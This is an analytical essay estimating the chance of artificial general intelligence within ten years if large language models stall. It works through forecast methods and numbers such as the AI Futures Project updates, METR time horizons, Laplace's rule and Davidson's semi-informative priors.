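# If large language models stall, how likely is AGI by another route within ten years?

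## The question, and what would count as an answer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Many people in and around the AI industry expect it within a few years, mostly because of the progress of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers first adjust the weights so that the network predicts the next word across an enormous body of text. They then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning (strengthening behaviour that earned a reward), until it follows instructions, reasons through problems and takes actions such as running code. For years, a dependable way to improve LLMs has been scaling, which means training larger networks on more text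 with more computing power ("compute"). The gains have been regular enough that forecasters can extend the trend to estimate a timeline, a probability distribution over when AGI arrives.

If LLM progress stops or slows sharply before AGI (a stall), AGI could still arrive soon, but probably only through a different paradigm, meaning a different basic method underlying a whole line of systems. How likely is that within five or ten years? The question is hypothetical for now. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecast dates earlier, which suggests that its forecasters had not seen a stall.

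In 2025 people argued over this question in the comments under an essay by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes thinks that LLMs will never scale to AGI and that somebody will instead work out a learning method like the human brain's, which needs far less compute. (*4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, a set of personal scenarios for AI progress, also calls such a method very plausible and cites Byrnes for the argument.) One commenter started from the same premise about LLMs but saw much less reason to expect AGI soon. The commenter wrote that the success of LLMs is the only reason anyone has very short timelines, and that without it there is "no compelling reason" to expect a much better paradigm in the next 5 or 10 years. The commenter also argued that neuroscience is an old field and still has not found the brain's core algorithm, if the brain has one, and that some intelligent behaviour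 from LLMs before they fizzled would not show that AGI was a single insight away. The commenter called the widespread expectation of AGI in a decade or so, even after a fizzle, a "cached belief", meaning an opinion people formed earlier and have not rechecked. The main reply was based on compute having become cheap enough for experiments at roughly the scale of a human brain.

The same commenter has since lost a bet about how long a software task LLMs would be able to complete, and in early 2026 said very short timelines were more likely than not. The commenter has therefore changed their mind about whether LLMs will stall, but losing the bet didn't refute the claim about what to expect if they do.

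### Three ways for language models to stall

Most people think of a stall as a technical ceiling, meaning that something about LLMs keeps them from ever becoming AGI, however much anyone spends. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini illustrates the usual argument by comparing it to building ever taller towers to reach the moon, where each tower gets closer but none will ever arrive. Carlini does not think anyone has established a clear limit of this kind, and recommends wide margins of error in both directions. *A Bear Case* argues for a more definite mechanism, in which LLMs are competent at problems whose solutions appear in their training data and at very similar problems, but generalize much less beyond these than people imagine. More training would then add separate areas of competence without connecting them.

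LLMs could hit a ceiling of this sort and still keep improving at some tasks. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* describes LLMs that get better at verifiable tasks, perhaps even at the research that improves LLMs, but still cannot come up with a new idea. It puts roughly 80% on a less dramatic outcome, in which LLMs neither become AGI nor automate that research, though it cautions against relying on the exact number. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* reports a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling would lead to AGI. An expert could give that answer and still expect LLMs to get there with better training methods, so the survey doesn't show how many expect a technical ceiling.

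LLMs could also stall because compute or data run short. The method might still work in principle, but companies could not afford the next few steps. Multiplying compute also multiplies its cost, the supply of human text is finite, and chips and power stations take time to build. Developers would learn much less about the flaws of LLMs, if they had any, than they would from hitting a technical ceiling. The shortage would also hold back any rival method that needed giant training runs, but it would barely affect one that worked on a handful of chips.

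Finally, governments could halt LLM progress by law or treaty. The effect on other routes would depend almost entirely on the wording. A cap on the size of training runs would let researchers keep working on small experimental models, and might push laboratories towards more efficient methods. A ban on all research aimed at AGI would stop that work too, if governments could enforce it.

"The chance of AGI if LLMs stall" is an average of several different chances, weighted by how likely each kind of stall is. Few people who quote such a figure say which stall they have in mind. One participant in the 2025 dispute who gave a number said it depended on the kind of stall. That seems right, because a forecaster who pictures a technical ceiling with funding intact should give a different answer from one who pictures an investment crash.

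### Where language models end and another route begins

The category "non-LLM" has no clear boundary. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) arranges the landmark discoveries behind today's chatbots as a family tree, where other lines could have branched off at each discovery.

| Date | Advance | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks | Programs built from simple connected units, loosely modelled on neurons |
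| 1967 | Multi-layer perceptron | A network with layers of units between input and output |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning | Training networks of many layers on large amounts of data |
| 2017 | Transformer, LLM | A design in which the network weighs each part of a text against the other parts |
| 2022 | Chat training | Using people's ratings of answers to turn a text predictor into an assistant |
| 2024 | Reasoning | Letting the model write out intermediate steps and spend more compute on each answer |

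On this picture, the useful question is how far back AGI and present LLMs share an ancestor. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. He also places two sceptics on the tree. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGIs may come from deep learning but not from LLMs, which puts the fork between AGI and LLMs at about 2017. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects AGI to combine insights from deep learning with something else, so his fork is earlier.

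The routes closest to LLMs are hard to classify. The weights of today's LLMs stay fixed once training ends. A model can use the text in front of it, but it keeps nothing when the session closes. Some people think this is most of what separates LLMs from AGI, and that a model with continual learning, which kept updating its weights as it worked, would close the gap. People with almost identical views about the technology disagree about whether such a model would still be an LLM. Some would call it an LLM with an added part, and others readily concede that it would no longer be one.

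AGI could come from an LLM with continual learning, a new deep-learning architecture or a method outside deep learning, and these routes should get different probabilities. Researchers who add continual learning to an LLM keep the chips, the software, the training data and most of the know-how, while those who abandon deep learning may keep very little of that. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* argues that if one trick on top of the current paradigm is enough, somebody may have found it already, whereas a major change of architecture and training would need at least five years. A brain-like method of the kind Byrnes expects is hard to classify, because it would be a neural network in some sense but might share little else with an LLM.

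Two forecasters can therefore give 10% and 30% for "AGI without LLMs" and disagree about nothing except the label.

### Four quantities behind one number

Even with the label settled, a forecast of AGI by another route involves four quantities that people often confuse. The first is the probability that a breakthrough occurs in a given period. The second is the probability that this breakthrough is enough for AGI, since a discovery can open a new paradigm and still leave other things missing, as deep learning did. The third is the development time, from the first statement of the method to a system that shows its full power. The fourth is the probability of AGI by a given date, which depends on the other three and is what most readers want to know.

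Forecasters often express the chance of a breakthrough as an annual rate, meaning the probability that it happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The probability over several years is one minus the chance that every year passes without a breakthrough. At 5% a year, the chance of no breakthrough in five years is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the chance of at least one is about 23%. Over ten years it is about 40%. Adding the annual rates would give 25% and 50%, which is too high because it counts again the cases in which a breakthrough had already happened. Conversely, a ten-year probability of 20% corresponds to about 2.2% a year.

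Now put the quantities together. Write *r* for the annual rate of breakthroughs, *s* for the chance that a breakthrough suffices and *d* for the development time in years. If only the first breakthrough counts, the probability of AGI within *T* years (where *T* is larger than *d*) is

$$P = s \cdot \left(1 - (1 - r)^{T-d}\right)$$

The exponent is *T* − *d* because a breakthrough in the last *d* years would leave too little time for development. Suppose, for illustration, that the annual chance of a breakthrough is 5%, that a breakthrough has an even chance of being sufficient, and that development takes five years. AGI within ten years then requires a breakthrough in the first five, so its probability is half of 23%, or about 11%. Allowing for a second breakthrough after an insufficient first one raises this only to about 12%. If development took two years, the probability would be about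 17%. The chance of a breakthrough at any time in the ten years is 40%, so mistaking it for the chance of AGI would give a figure that is far too high.

If AGI needs two separate discoveries, each with a 5% chance of being made in any given year, the chance of having both within ten years is about 16%, not counting development time. The number of missing discoveries therefore matters about as much as how fast researchers make them, and there is no good way to know that number in advance.

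The formula can also be too pessimistic. It assumes the discovery is still to come, but the right idea may already exist in an obscure paper, without impressive results so far. In that case only development remains. An outside observer could not easily tell whether someone has already had the idea.

A constant annual rate is also an assumption. It treats discovery as memoryless, meaning that ten years without success don't change the chance of success in the eleventh. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* describes theoretical breakthroughs as roughly memoryless, but states that it has no principled way to derive the rate. One could instead argue that the rate rises, because more researchers and compute go into the search each year. One could also argue that it falls, as Alexander implicitly does by estimating the wait from the time since past advances.

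### What the forecasts mean by AGI

The definition at the top, human-level performance on virtually any cognitive task, is common, but not everyone who gives dates for AGI uses it. Looser definitions require human-level performance only on most knowledge work. Some forecasts are for an earlier milestone. AI Futures Project, for example, tracks the Automated Coder, the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. That milestone covers only one occupation, so LLMs could reach it and then stall while still unable to do plenty of other cognitive work.

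People who expect a new paradigm tend to use a different standard. One test from the 2025 dispute is whether an AI could write a business plan, found the company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help. This tests the ability to work out unfamiliar things over a long project, so an AI that already knew a great deal could fail. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* defines AGI as something that changes the world on a very large scale the way humanity did, by getting better at figuring things out and then using the results to build powerful things. A narrow program that found a way to manufacture objects atom by atom might change the world just as much, but it would not be AGI under this definition.

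These differences in definition affect whether LLMs count as having stalled, as well as when AGI would arrive. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* describes a hypothetical LLM that has a 50% chance of completing, within hours, any familiar kind of task that would take a human a thousand years, but that cannot produce a new idea. It says this would not be AGI. Someone who defines AGI as the ability to do most knowledge work might well say that LLMs had reached it, and so had not stalled.

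## How far short forecasts depend on language models

The forecasters who expect AGI soonest have published their methods in some detail, and almost all of their inputs are measurements of LLMs. If LLMs stalled, most of these inputs would stop being useful for prediction at the same time, and the forecasts contain very little to replace them.

### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, in April 2025. The first revision, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told followers that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and gave a new date of around 2030.

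In April 2026 the forecasters moved their dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder (the date by which he gives it an even chance of arriving) went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. The forecasting model tracks effective compute, which is training compute adjusted upwards for better algorithms, and the forecasters have to estimate how much of it an Automated Coder would take. They originally based that estimate on time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that it completes with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. The forecasters chose the horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need and worked out when the trend would reach it.

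Two judgements about that trend changed in April, and the reasons given were all observations of LLMs. New models persuaded Kokotajlo and Lifland that the horizon was doubling every 4 or 4.5 months rather than every 5.5. Kokotajlo also came to think that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one year rather than three, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a plain exponential trend, that second change removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly half a year. The AI Futures Project also cited the revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had passed $2.5 billion a year within nine months of release.

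By August the forecasters had grown unhappy with basing their forecasts on the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether the trend should bend upwards, which can change the forecast dates enormously. So the forecasters added two other methods, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, and they prefer the second. Uplift is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. A programmer who gets no help has an uplift of 1, so the forecasters subtract 1 to get AI's contribution, estimate how fast that doubles, and extend the trend until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. They estimate that uplift is about 2 and would reach 20 in 2028 on this trend, which means AI's contribution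 would rise from 1 to 19, a little over four doublings.

The new methods made the forecast less dependent on METR's set of tasks but no less dependent on LLMs, since uplift measures how much LLMs help programmers and revenue measures what customers pay for LLMs.

The largest revision came in November, after METR had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters translated this into progress running at 1.7 times its historical pace because of AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance to so large a figure by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would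 rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They reached that date by several methods:

| Method | What it extends | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress, applied to AI's skill at choosing research ideas | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
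| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | How much more AI speeds up software research with each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only those simulated histories that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, a stricter standard than ordinary human-level AGI. The newsletter writer Zvi read the same evidence but did not go as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

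These November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. That assumption excludes a halt by law, treaty or agreement among companies, but not a technical ceiling or a shortage of chips, so the forecasters have to cover those possibilities in the later part of their distributions. That part mostly represents slower progress along the same route. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that its later dates spread out partly because it expects growth in compute and the number of human researchers to slow over time. None of the methods in the table has a term for LLMs failing and something else succeeding, so the later part of these distributions should not be taken as the chance of AGI after a stall.

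### Compute, money and researchers up to 2030

*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a less aggressive case and explains more of what drives the trends. The article, updated in October 2026, names four drivers of progress, all of which are ways of building or using LLMs. Companies train larger base models, use reinforcement learning to teach them to reason, let them think longer about each question, and give them tools and memory to carry out long tasks.

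The author then extends two trends. The first is the revenue of frontier AI companies, which is around $100 billion a year and has more than tripled annually. Four more years of tripling would multiply it by 81, which the author rounds to $10 trillion in about 2030, and systems that earned that much could probably do most remote work. The second is METR's time horizon, which stood at about three hours at 80% reliability in September 2026. Models would need about six more doublings to reach a month of working hours, which would happen in 2028 if each doubling took four months.

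Neither trend can continue for long without more compute and more researchers, which is the basis for the 2030 date. The compute available for AI grows about threefold a year. Much of that growth came from AI taking a larger share of the most advanced chip production, but the share is already about half, so it can double only once more. After that, growth depends on new factories and on chip-printing machines, which one company, ASML, makes. The author thinks chip production might then grow by as little as 20% a year. With chips improving by 30% a year, compute would grow by about 50% a year. Progress that used to take two years would take three to five, or five to seven if the research workforce also stopped growing quickly.

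The author very roughly assigns 40% to a fast scenario in which AI with transformative effects arrives within the next few years, 30% to a medium scenario that ends before 2036, and 30% to everything else, but warns that these weights move by 25 points depending on the day. If the fast scenario runs to the end of 2029, its 40% implies a chance of about 15% a year. The medium scenario's 30% is half of the remaining 60%, which implies about 11% a year over six years.

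The argument about chips and researchers doesn't rely on measuring LLMs, but the spending that pushes compute towards its limits depends on LLM revenue. In the author's account, models must earn enough after each round of training to pay for the next. The author thinks the strongest case against AGI by 2030 is a scenario in which LLMs become superhuman at clearly defined tasks but stay poor at long, messy ones. In that scenario, revenue stops growing once LLMs have automated everything that is easy to check, and investment in research then falls.

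That would be a stall. 80,000 Hours gives no probability for AGI in such a world. The closest it comes is a list of obstacles that includes this one and the lack of continual learning. Most of them look surmountable to the author, but they could push AGI into the late 2030s. The author also expects at least one new driver of progress by 2030, and names learning from little data and updating weights after training as weaknesses researchers are working on. The article therefore allows for some new ideas, but it isn't clear how far the author would still expect them if LLMs were failing, because that expectation rests on the same growth in compute and research staff.

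### A forecast paced by compute

One forecast from an online discussion in 2025 ties its probabilities to compute even more directly. The forecaster gave a 10% chance of AGI in 2025–2027, 30% by about 2030, and a further 50% over 2030–2045, which leaves 20% for later dates, partly to allow for a coordinated pause. The median was about 2034. Taking "by about 2030" to mean the end of that year, the yearly figures are:

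| Period | Probability added | Added per year | Annual rate, if AGI has not yet arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2027 | 10 points | 3.3 points | 3.5% |
| 2028–2030 | 20 points | 6.7 points | 8.0% |
| 2031–2045 | 50 points | 3.3 points | 8.0% |

The forecaster's most likely single years for AGI are 2028–2030. The forecaster treated each tenfold increase in compute as a new attempt at AGI with a larger system. Two more of these increases looked feasible by about 2030, or one every three years. The thousandfold increase after that takes fifteen years, or five years per tenfold step, so there are fewer new attempts each year and AGI is less likely to arrive in any one of them. If AGI still isn't working in the early 2030s, after engineers have had time to get what they can out of the systems built by about 2030, then systems of that size are probably not enough.

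The annual rate in the last column stays at about 8% after 2030, even though the probability added per year halves, because the probability that AGI has not yet arrived keeps shrinking. An annual rate of 8% from 2031 gives 50% at the end of 2034, which matches the stated median. The forecaster expected fewer jumps in compute in the slower years, but also more time for the tedious engineering that new systems need. On these numbers, someone who reaches 2031 without AGI should consider it about as likely to arrive in the coming year as they did in 2029. 80,000 Hours is more pessimistic and expects the yearly chance to drop substantially if AI cannot contribute to AI research by 2028–2032.

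At 8% a year, the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2030 is about 57%. This forecast assumes only that AGI has not arrived by 2030, which would be much weaker evidence against LLMs than a stall. LLMs could still be improving then, with compute still growing, and much of the 57% presumably comes from such cases, so it should not be used as the chance of AGI after LLMs have stalled.

### Timelines from before language models dominated

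The commenter who opened this dispute in 2025 claimed that the success of LLMs is the only reason anyone has very short timelines. If so, people who formed their views before that success should have expected AGI much later, or at least not within a few years.

The evidence mostly fits the idea that short forecasts depend on language models. In a 2025 podcast conversation, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, recalled what they would have forecast before they looked into AI. Erdil's median for economic growth of 30% a year, which he would expect only from very capable AI, might have been 200 years away. Barnett would have guessed late in the 21st century. Erdil's median for AI that could do any remote job fell from 40 years away in late 2023 to about 30 in 2025. The observation that moved him most in that period was that the leading AI companies' revenue grew faster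 than he had expected. In 2025 Barnett expected the capabilities needed for 30% growth in 10 to 15 years, or perhaps less. The 80,000 Hours author, who has written about AGI since 2014, remembers that AGI within five years seemed very unlikely then.

These are recollections, and economic growth is a poor proxy for AGI because regulation and slow adoption could hold growth back for years after AGI exists. Some futurists also picked dates around 2030 long before LLMs, usually by extrapolating the falling price of computing. Their dates don't refute the claim, because a forecast of 2030 made in 2005 was a long timeline, and people could believe it without having seen an impressive AI system.

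Two more careful forecasts from just before the chatbot boom gave AGI by the mid-2030s a chance well below one half but well above zero. The biological anchors report of 2020 starts from the computing power of the human brain, and Tom Davidson's prior of 2021 starts from the record of AI research. So the success of LLMs does seem to have turned "possible within fifteen years" into "likely within five", but that doesn't mean that without LLMs there would be no reason to take the possibility of AGI within ten years seriously.

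### Is a stall visible yet?

As of late November 2026 the published measurements show no general stall. Several of them would be slow to reveal one, however.

According to 80,000 Hours, METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months before 2024 and has doubled about every four months since. The best models' time horizon at 50% reliability now exceeds 16 hours, which is longer than METR's tasks can measure well. If progress on very long tasks had stopped this autumn, the 50% chart could hardly show it. The time horizon at 80% reliability is about three hours, which is still within the range the tasks can measure.

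The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon is around 20 times METR's figure for software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, but only a third to a half of METR's figure for tasks picked at random from an AI company's work. Redwood Research thinks this second gap is not growing quickly, but Naam disagrees in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, Naam finds that at 80% reliability OpenAI's real tasks lengthened far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would predict. If that holds up, the short forecasts rely on a trend that overstates progress in ordinary work. However, Naam's finding covers four months in which the benchmark trend may have been unusually fast,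 and it shows slow growth rather than a stall.

The other main yardstick, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so it can keep rising after models have saturated any single test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's own version of the index. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses also show an acceleration, by a factor of anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

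It is less clear whether outsiders could see the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), Zvi concedes that somebody who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. The unreleased models rule out that reading. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This matters because an acceleration caused by a burst of extra compute would probably fade.

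There are two good reasons for caution. First, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this and said the company would publish its own analysis. Second, METR's headline estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and the sceptics mostly grant that LLMs will keep improving at those. The autumn's mathematical results have the same limitation. Zvi's *AI #196* reports a proof by Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If the proof is correct, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that LLMs can only handle close relatives of problems in their training data. But a computer can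 check a proof in a way that it cannot check a business plan.

Revenue is a rougher measure, but it covers messier work. In May, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualized rate of 8-fold in 2026. By the end of September, 80,000 Hours put the 2026 rate at 5.5-fold. So growth may have slowed during the year, though it was still faster than in 2025.

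A slowdown could follow even if LLMs have no technical ceiling. Reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training compute in 2024, so companies could increase it much faster than the total. It now makes up more than half, so from here it can grow only about as fast as the total. Limits on chips start to matter a couple of years later. Companies could also slow down on purpose, and there is currently more visible support for that than evidence of a technical ceiling. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him.

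### When the estimate after a stall matters

All this bears on the probability that LLMs will stall. To get from there to an overall forecast one needs the law of total probability, which splits the chance of an event into the cases in which it could happen:

$$P(\text{AGI}) = P(\text{stall}) \cdot P(\text{AGI} \mid \text{stall}) + P(\text{no stall}) \cdot P(\text{AGI} \mid \text{no stall})$$

The vertical bar means "given", so the second factor, P(AGI | stall), is the conditional estimate, the chance of AGI if LLMs have stalled. All the terms must use the same definition of AGI and the same ten-year period.

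Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a stall is 40% and that the chance of AGI within ten years is 70% without one. The no-stall case then contributes 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 percentage points, to the overall chance of AGI. If the chance of AGI after a stall is 3%, the stall case adds about 1 point; at 20% it adds 8, and at 50% it adds 20. The overall chance is therefore 43%, 50% or 62%. Two people whose estimates for the stall case are 3% and 50%, a factor of about 17 apart, would differ by less than 20 points overall.

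How much the conditional estimate matters depends mainly on how likely the stall is. Keeping the 70% and varying the chance of a stall gives:

| Chance of a stall | Conditional estimate 3% | Conditional estimate 20% | Conditional estimate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 65% | 68% |
| 40% | 43% | 50% | 62% |
| 80% | 16% | 30% | 54% |

Somebody who shares the AI Futures Project's confidence in LLMs is near the top row and doesn't need a precise estimate for other routes. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* puts roughly 80% on LLMs falling short, which is closer to the bottom row. In that row, the conditional estimate determines whether AGI within ten years is improbable or more likely than not.

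The conditional estimate also depends on the period. It can hardly be large for anyone over two or three years, since LLMs would have to stall and another method would have to go from promising to finished in that time. Ten or fifteen years leave enough time for both. The estimate also matters more to people who have to prepare for an unfamiliar kind of AGI. In the 40% row, AGI after a stall makes up about 3% of all cases in which AGI arrives if the conditional estimate is 3%, and about a third if it is 50%.

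Readers cannot infer a forecaster's estimate of AGI conditional on a stall from the overall forecast alone. Suppose two forecasters both give AGI a 70% chance if LLMs don't stall. One puts the chance of a stall at 40% and the chance of AGI after a stall at 20%, while the other puts them at 80% and 45%. Both arrive at 50% overall. They would appear to agree until LLMs stalled, when the first should drop to 20% and the second only to 45%.

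## Estimates from seventy years without AGI

The simplest way to forecast AGI without considering LLMs is to start from how long researchers have tried and failed to build it. They have been trying since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. A forecaster who knew only this could still estimate the probability of AGI in the next ten years.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on a similar problem, the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the last *N* days. Three sunrises don't justify certainty about a fourth, even though the observed frequency is 100%. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. He began by treating every value of that chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then gave higher values more weight after each sunrise. The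 probability of another sunrise is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which is the frequency you get after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

For AGI the record is all failures. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). If 1956 and 2026 both count, there will have been 71 failed years by the start of 2027, so the chance for 2027 is 1/73. If 2027 fails too, the chance for 2028 is 1/74, and so on. The chance that five years in a row all fail is

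$$\frac{72}{73}\times\frac{73}{74}\times\frac{74}{75}\times\frac{75}{76}\times\frac{76}{77}=\frac{72}{77}$$

because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. That leaves 5/77, or about 6.5%, for AGI within five years. The same calculation for ten years gives 10/82, or about 12%.

The rule behind these figures gives absurd answers for the early years, even though the figures themselves look reasonable. At Dartmouth in 1956, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The answer also depends on the unit of time. The ten-year chance in 1956 would have been 99% with one-month trials and 83% with two-year trials.

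Seventy-one years without AGI have corrected most of that early optimism, but not all of it. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived yet. In 1956 people also had reason to doubt it because very ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. The rule now gives even odds of AGI within another 72 years, about as long as the search has already lasted, by the same reasoning as Lindy's law.

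### Davidson's four inputs

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) tried to correct flaws in Laplace's rule. He considered what someone should believe about AGI timelines if they had been isolated since 1956 and received only a yearly note giving the number of AI researchers, the compute they use, and whether AGI exists yet. His definition of AGI is slightly stricter than the usual one because it also requires the system to cost no more than a human doing the same work.

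Laplace's rule contains four choices that one can make differently. The most important is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the very first trial, which Laplace's rule fixes at one half. Another is the number of virtual successes, meaning the imaginary successes added to the record, which controls how quickly failures wear the estimate down. The remaining two are the date from which failures count and the definition of a trial. Write the first-trial probability as 1/*N*, the number of failed trials as *n* and the number of virtual successes as *v*. The chance that the next trial succeeds is then

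$$\frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a hundred years go by without success. With one virtual success the estimate falls to 1/200. With ten it falls only to 1/110, as if one had known the difficulty almost exactly from the start, and with a tenth of one it collapses to 1/1100. Davidson finds the last two reactions unreasonable and prefers a value between a half and one. With one virtual success, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is simply

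$$\frac{m}{N + n + m - 1}$$

and a first-trial probability of 1/*N* amounts to an even chance of success within *N* − 1 trials.

The starting date matters little. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson gets a 4.2% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 if he counts from 1956, and 4.8% if he counts from 2000, when a computer with roughly the power of a human brain first cost less than a billion dollars. He also tries counting from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always wanted to automate their work. With less weight on ancient years, because technology advanced so slowly then, he gets about 3%.

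### Where 1 in 300 comes from

The first-trial probability affects the answer more than anything else, and no formula gives it. Davidson looked for reference classes, which are groups of past or present projects that resemble AGI in some respect, and used each to estimate a project's chance of success in its first year.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
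|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; about 1/300 on a conservative reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
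| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the ambitious technologies, Davidson lists 11 successes from fields such as physics, medicine and transport, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failed projects and AGI may be harder than most of the items on it, he gives AGI a 25% chance within its first hundred years on the conservative reading, which corresponds to a first-year chance of 1/300. Ignoring both concerns and giving AGI even odds within 75 years would raise the first-year chance to 1/76, and AGI would now have about a 6% chance of arriving in the next ten years.

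To check the method, Davidson supposes that scientific fields in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies. He expects fewer than 0.5 of them, on average, to arrive in a decade. Applying a high first-trial probability to all ten would predict far more inventions than anyone expects. He says this objection is hard to make cleanly, and he gives little weight to the exact ceiling it implies for the probability.

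The ceiling of 1/130 comes from history. If only two developments have ever transformed society as much as AGI might, the yearly chance of another is small, even allowing for faster technological progress today, and the chance that it will be AGI is smaller still. The mathematical conjectures have by far the best data, though proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI. AI Impacts, a research group, found that an open conjecture has roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year.

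Davidson combined all this by judgement and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best single figure, "perhaps higher". He calls every one of the arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three in either direction. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a widely read summary, gives the first-trial probability as 4%. That is actually the resulting chance of AGI by 2036, and the first-trial probability is about a twelfth of it.)

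### From 4% to 15%, depending on what counts as a trial

If each calendar year is a trial, with 64 failures by the end of 2020 and 16 years to go, the formula gives 16/(300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2%. The failures lower the estimate only slightly. If Davidson had ignored them, he would have got 5.2%. At 1/300 a year, 64 failures are roughly what one should expect, so they are weak evidence that AGI is harder than it looked. Within this framework, the long record of failure therefore doesn't justify an estimate far below 5%. To arrive at one, a forecaster must have expected, before research began, that AGI would take many centuries.

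Counting calendar years doesn't account for how much research is done in each one. Davidson's second version instead counts a trial each time the total number of researcher-years spent on AI grows by 1%. He assumed growth of 4.3% a year for a typical scientific field, based on the long-run growth of research in the United States, and 11% a year for AI, based on a count of published papers. A year of AI research therefore counts as about 2.5 years in a typical field. This raises the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 to 8%, with a range of 2% to 15%.

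The third version counts a trial each time the compute in the largest training run so far grows by 1%. Compute has grown much faster than the number of researchers, and Davidson's central estimate for 2036 rises to 15%. Part of this increase comes from his assumptions about when to start counting. He gives half the weight to starting only when training runs reached the compute a brain would use in about two weeks, which excludes most of the past failures.

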